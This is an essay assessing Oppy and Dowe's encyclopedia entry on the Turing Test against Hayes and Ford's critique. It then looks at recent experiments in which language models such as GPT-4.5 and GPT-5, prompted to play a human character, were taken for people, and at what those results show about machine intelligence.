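The computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford attacked the test as a research goal in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). One of their complaints is that the machine succeeds when the interrogator finds no difference between it and a person. We can always suspect that the interrogator didn't look hard enough, so the inquiry has no natural end. Oppy and Dowe reply that Turing used ordinary judges so that irrelevant differences would go unnoticed.

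This reply is hard to reconcile with section 4.4, where Oppy and Dowe give more weight to sessions with skilled interrogators. They could say that the interrogators should be skilled at testing intelligence and not at spotting machines' quirks, but someone would then have to decide which differences are quirks. They would do better to accept that the inquiry has no natural end, because on their own view further results can always change the verdict.

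Hayes and Ford also say that researchers can learn from the test only whether a machine has succeeded completely. In their example, a man pretending to be a woman would almost always lose if a tenth of what he said seemed unfeminine. Oppy and Dowe answer that this depends on how many questions he faces. If each answer has a one in ten chance of giving him away, he survives five questions 59 percent of the time, twenty questions 12 percent and fifty questions about half a percent. So their answer works for short sessions, but they need long ones for strong evidence. Their other suggestion, that judges should give probabilities, is more useful here because it would show how close he came to succeeding. Proudfoot points out that researchers could also vary the difficulty by changing the human player's age or linguistic ability, though she says nobody knows whether this would help them make progress.

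Hayes and Ford also claim, mistakenly, that half the human population would fail the test, since the interrogator must call one of the two players a machine. As Oppy and Dowe note, an interrogator's mistaking a person for a machine is no evidence about the person's intelligence.

Shieber picks out a better argument from their paper, that judges change over time. By the 1990s, people could easily unmask programs like ELIZA that would have convinced them twenty-five years earlier. This is a problem for anyone who wants the test to be a fixed target. It also affects the probabilistic reading, because the same success rate may be stronger evidence in one decade than in another.

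Hayes and Ford doubt that an artificial human being is worth building, since the world already has plenty of human intelligence. Oppy and Dowe agree that making artificial people should not be the central ambition of AI research. They say there is no reason to think Turing saw it that way, and little evidence that any other serious thinker has. There is at least some evidence in a 1993 definition by Ginsberg, quoted by Shieber, which describes the field as the enterprise of "constructing a physical symbol system that can reliably pass the Turing Test".

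Even if the test turns out almost impossibly hard to pass, as Hayes and Ford believe, Oppy and Dowe would keep it as a long-term aim but put few resources into it.

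## Do later chatbots and language models change the verdict?

Oppy and Dowe first published their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on 9 April 2003, when conversational programs were easy to tell from people. They revised it on 28 July 2005 and 13 May 2008. The latest substantial revision probably dates from 2020 or 2021, because the current text cites work from 2020 and a 2023 philosophy blog essay, *How and Why ChatGPT Failed The Turing Test*, cites the encyclopedia's Winter 2021 edition. The entry discusses GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, but none of its successors.

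### What the revisions changed

In section 1, Oppy and Dowe require a program to withstand repeated questioning by people who know that one of the two players is a machine. They word this requirement identically in the 2003 and current versions, and draw the same conclusion from it. Most of their changes are to their account of the machines.

In 2003 Oppy and Dowe wrote that Loebner Prize entrants faced a "limited" Turing Test, but they dropped the word "limited" in 2005. According to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), the contest ran from 1991 to 2019, with sessions of five to 25 minutes, and offered $25,000 for a program that could fool half the judges in typed conversation. No program won that money. Oppy and Dowe say in every edition that the entrants were competing only for the small annual prize for the best program, and that nobody expected the entrants'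 methods to lead to a real pass.

The current text adds three programs that did better. In 2014, Eugene Goostman fooled 33 percent of the judges at a competition, and people claimed that it had passed the Turing Test. PC Therapist had fooled 50 percent in 1991, and Cleverbot did better still in a 2011 demonstration. Oppy and Dowe discount all three results because the trials were very small, so they give no strong reason to think that an average interrogator would do as badly. Goostman's developers also gave it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which Temtsin and colleagues suspect made the judges more forgiving.

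The claim about Goostman relied on Turing's forecast, since fooling 33 percent of judges beats the 30 percent the forecast implies. Oppy and Dowe now answer that the time limit and the percentage are adjustable, a point missing from section 1 of the 2003, 2005 and 2008 editions. The addition is useful because readers of the earlier versions could easily have mistaken the forecast for the pass mark.

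They also cut an argument based on Descartes, whom they quoted at length up to 2008. They reasoned that if only thinking things can answer sensibly whatever anyone says to them, then evidence that something known to be a machine can do this is evidence that machines can think. In the current text they say only that some people see the Turing Test prefigured in Descartes. The argument would be useful now, but someone who shares Descartes's view and then meets a machine that converses could conclude either that the machine thinks or that conversation doesn't require thought after all. Many people have reacted to language models in the second way.

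### GPT-3 and the missing body

Oppy and Dowe grant that GPT-3 is quite good at producing fiction, poetry, jokes, computer code and news articles, but say it is "not close to passing the Turing Test" because it neither perceives nor acts, and whether it understands anything is highly contentious. They leave open whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 could pass if somebody linked it to perceptual inputs and behavioural outputs.

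A machine's lack of eyes or hands and doubts about its understanding are not, as they stand, good enough reasons to deny that it has passed the Turing Test. The players in Turing's game communicate only in text, so a machine doesn't need eyes or hands to take part. And a pass is supposed to be evidence about whether a machine understands. If doubts about its understanding could show that it had not passed, we would have to settle whether it understands before running the test.

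They have a better argument elsewhere in the entry. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a Total Turing Test, in which a robot must respond as a person would to everything it senses, not only to typed messages. Oppy and Dowe reply that it isn't clear that any system could pass Turing's test and fail Harnad's. Harnad himself thinks it quite likely that a machine would need a robot's abilities in order to use language successfully, so they see no reason to replace Turing's test with his. They add that a plausible conversationalist has to keep up with events in the world, as someone chatting during a football match has to follow the game. On this view, GPT-3 would fail because a machine without senses would sooner or later say something that revealed it wasn't human.

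Later models count against the prediction that a machine would need a robot's abilities to pass the typed test, at least for short sessions. Language models without bodies have won more than half their sessions against people. If a machine can pass without a robot's abilities, Harnad has a reason to want a separate test. Oppy and Dowe could still say that much longer sessions would expose the missing body, but they would need to show it.

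*Human or Machine?* (2026) covers systems that hold spoken conversations. In English, people took the most successful of these systems for human 38 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for human speakers. Oppy and Dowe wouldn't treat an artificial-sounding voice as a sign of low intelligence, since Turing chose typing to hide that sort of clue. But the result is a reason not to assume that success in text carries over to other kinds of conversation.

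### What the tests found

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, ran the best-known Turing test of language models in *Large language models pass the Turing test* (2025). Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes in total, then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, with and without instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist, and GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, without those instructions.

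When GPT-4.5 played the character, interrogators picked it as the person in 73 percent of its sessions. They picked LLaMA in 56 percent, ELIZA in 23 percent and GPT-4o in 21 percent. Interrogators recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, picked GPT-4.5 in 76 percent of 147 sessions, and undergraduates picked it in 69 percent of 107 sessions.

A machine has now fulfilled Turing's forecast, about 25 years later than he predicted. Interrogators identified GPT-4.5 correctly only 27 percent of the time, far below the 70 percent that Turing allowed, and 254 sessions are enough to answer the complaint about small trials. Interrogators had only about two and a half minutes with each player, but Jones and Bergen later ran 396 sessions of 15 minutes with 205 people. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then, and won 59 percent of the time. LLaMA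 won 56 percent of the time, as it had in the shorter sessions.

Temtsin and colleagues, who include Proudfoot, got a very different result. They wanted to follow Turing's instructions more closely than anyone had before, so they set no time limit and also ran his game between a man and a woman as a benchmark. They tested GPT-4-Turbo in 37 sessions, with each participant taking part only once, and only one interrogator mistook the machine for the person. The participants needed more than five minutes, and the team suggests that shorter time limits may explain why others reported passes.

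LLaMA's results count against that explanation, since it did equally well in five minutes and in fifteen. The choice of model could explain more, because GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-4-Turbo also did much worse than ELIZA did for Jones and Bergen. A program with ELIZA's 23 percent win rate would have only about a 1 in 1,300 chance of winning at most one of 37 sessions. Nobody thinks ELIZA is the more intelligent of the two, so win rates from different experiments can't simply be compared.

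Temtsin and colleagues also describe a test in which ChatGPT-4 played ten seven-minute sessions and the interrogator identified it in nine. The researcher who ran the test concluded that ChatGPT-4 had a 0.98 percent chance of passing the Turing Test, but that figure is the chance of getting exactly nine out of ten right by tossing a coin. In a much larger test, about 1.5 million people played the online game "Human or Not?", chatting for two minutes with one hidden partner. They identified the chatbots about 60 percent of the time.

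The table compares four of these tests on the variables that Oppy and Dowe name.

| Test | Machine | Length | Interrogators | Number of games | Machine taken for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Human or Not?" | Several chatbots | 2 minutes, one partner | General public | Over 10 million | About 40% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with character | 5 minutes, two players | Prolific users and undergraduates | 254 | 73% |
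| Jones and Bergen, longer version | GPT-5 with character | 15 minutes, two players | Prolific users | 396, shared among several machines | 59% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit, two players | University community, without experts | 37 | 3% |

None of these tests used highly skilled interrogators. Temtsin and colleagues deliberately excluded computer scientists and philosophers, because Turing said in 1952 that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines. The human players were also volunteers with no special skill at proving themselves human. By the standard in section 4.4 of the entry, then, the results give some reason to think that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are intelligent, but this evidence is much weaker than what Oppy and Dowe expect from many long sessions against a variety of skilled people.

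ELIZA's score shows that winning one short session is weak evidence of intelligence. In the earlier example without mimics, an ordinary program won 10 percent of its sessions, and five straight wins made intelligence 97 percent likely. If an ordinary program wins 23 percent, as ELIZA did, the same five wins make intelligence only about 33 percent likely. GPT-4.5 played far too many sessions for its score to be an ordinary program's lucky run, but it could still be a skilled mimic.

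Some researchers have started to collect more detailed data. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), 36 people completed a Turing Test in Finnish, with an OpenAI model as the machine. After every answer, the interrogator chose between the two players and rated their confidence, which is close to Oppy and Dowe's suggestion that judges should state probabilities. The researchers report that the model passed. French expected questions about shared culture to expose machines, so passing in a language with only about five million speakers is some evidence against him, though the test was small.

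### Playing a character

The instructions given to a model make a large difference. In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute sessions, no machine won half the time unless it was told to play the character. *Who are you?* (2026) makes the same point about their earlier work with GPT-4, which succeeded 49.7 percent of the time with the best instructions, while real people convinced the interrogator 66 percent of the time.

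Failing the test when not playing a character is weak evidence against a chatbot's intelligence, because chatbots often tell people what they are. In *How and Why ChatGPT Failed The Turing Test*, a philosopher had a friend put 15 questions to ChatGPT, starting with whether it was a chatbot. It said yes, and he concluded that it had failed the test and therefore doesn't think. But ChatGPT behaved like Oppy and Dowe's honest machine. The philosopher also knew from the start which answers came from the machine, so the exercise wasn't an imitation game.

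Success with the character is harder to interpret. In an earlier test with a single hidden player, Jones and Bergen told the model that it was "pretty bad at math" and not very knowledgeable. Temtsin and colleagues compare this to Goostman's pose as a boy. Oppy and Dowe think success is good evidence partly because the interrogator can ask about arithmetic, games and politics. If the character is supposed to be ignorant, the interrogator learns very little from a shrug or a wrong answer. The model may well be able to do the arithmetic, but these conversations are a poor way to find out. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says that well-prompted models can match people's "tone, directness, humor and fallibility", which is a much narrower claim than that they showed a wide range of abilities.

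*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) takes the stricter view that Turing never meant his test for machines engineered specifically to pass it. Turing hoped that a machine would learn from teaching, as a child does, and that human fallibility would appear naturally, without special "coaching". Language models do learn from human writing, but instructing one to play an introvert who uses slang looks a lot like coaching.

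Oppy and Dowe have no rule against coached machines and don't need one, because they can treat coaching as background evidence. If we know that somebody designed a machine to seem human, we should think mimicry more likely from the start, and the same run of wins should do less to raise our confidence that it thinks. They also argue that contests like the Loebner Prize don't discredit the test, because everyone knows the prizes go to programs that clearly don't pass. That defence doesn't apply to GPT-4.5, which did win its test, though with help from its instructions.

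### Have language models passed?

Some people think that language models have passed the Turing Test and are intelligent, others that they have passed without being intelligent, and others that they haven't passed. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist Rapaport (2026) sorts out this dispute by separating three questions: whether a model has passed, whether it passed in the right way (for instance, by using the same sort of processes as a thinking person), and whether it is intelligent.

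Rapaport thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a model has passed "the" Turing Test, because there are only various Turing-like tests. He would rather ask whether any system has consistently passed many of them, in the opinion of many judges. Oppy and Dowe want something very similar. So far, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 have done well in timed sessions with ordinary people, while GPT-4-Turbo has done badly in untimed ones. These experiments don't show how GPT-5 would do without a time limit, or how much a better character would have helped GPT-4-Turbo.

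Rapaport also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. In a friendly conversation, an ordinary person talks to the model and doesn't notice, or doesn't care, that it is a machine. Rapaport counts even someone who accepts an AI-written answer from Google as a kind of judge. In aggressive probing, an expert compares the model with an ideally intelligent human being and finds something missing. Judges tend to pass models after friendly conversation and fail them after aggressive probing.

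This explains much of the disagreement, but Oppy and Dowe would reject both ways of running the test. They say that fooling ordinary observers outside the game isn't enough, since the interrogator has to know that one of the players is a machine. A comparison with an ideal human being is too demanding, because many real people would fail it. Jones and Bergen's interrogators fall between the two. They were looking for a machine and had a real person to compare it with, but they had no particular expertise. A better test would keep the real person and use more skilled interrogators.

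People who say that models have passed without being intelligent often point to how they work. Rapaport describes a language model, to a first approximation, as "super-autocomplete" that repeatedly adds a likely next piece of text, based on what people have written on billions of web pages. In 2003 it was reasonable to think a skilled mimic far-fetched, since the only detailed example was Block's table, which was impossible to build. The machines that win now are trained on human text to produce more of it, so mimicry is a serious possibility even before the test begins. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of intelligence, unless predicting human text this well itself requires intelligence. Dowe's work on compression gives some support to that idea, but more wins in the imitation game won't show whether it is true.

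Rapaport thinks that this matters less than whether people treat the models as intelligent. He says that Turing was right to set aside the question of what intelligence "really is", and that passing a test is irrelevant to the social and moral problems of taking a model's output at face value. He is surely right on the second point, because a machine that wins by deceiving an interrogator hasn't shown that anyone should trust its answers. But Oppy and Dowe could not agree to set aside the question of what intelligence is, because they value the test as evidence of whether a machine is intelligent, and people can treat a machine as intelligent when it isn't.
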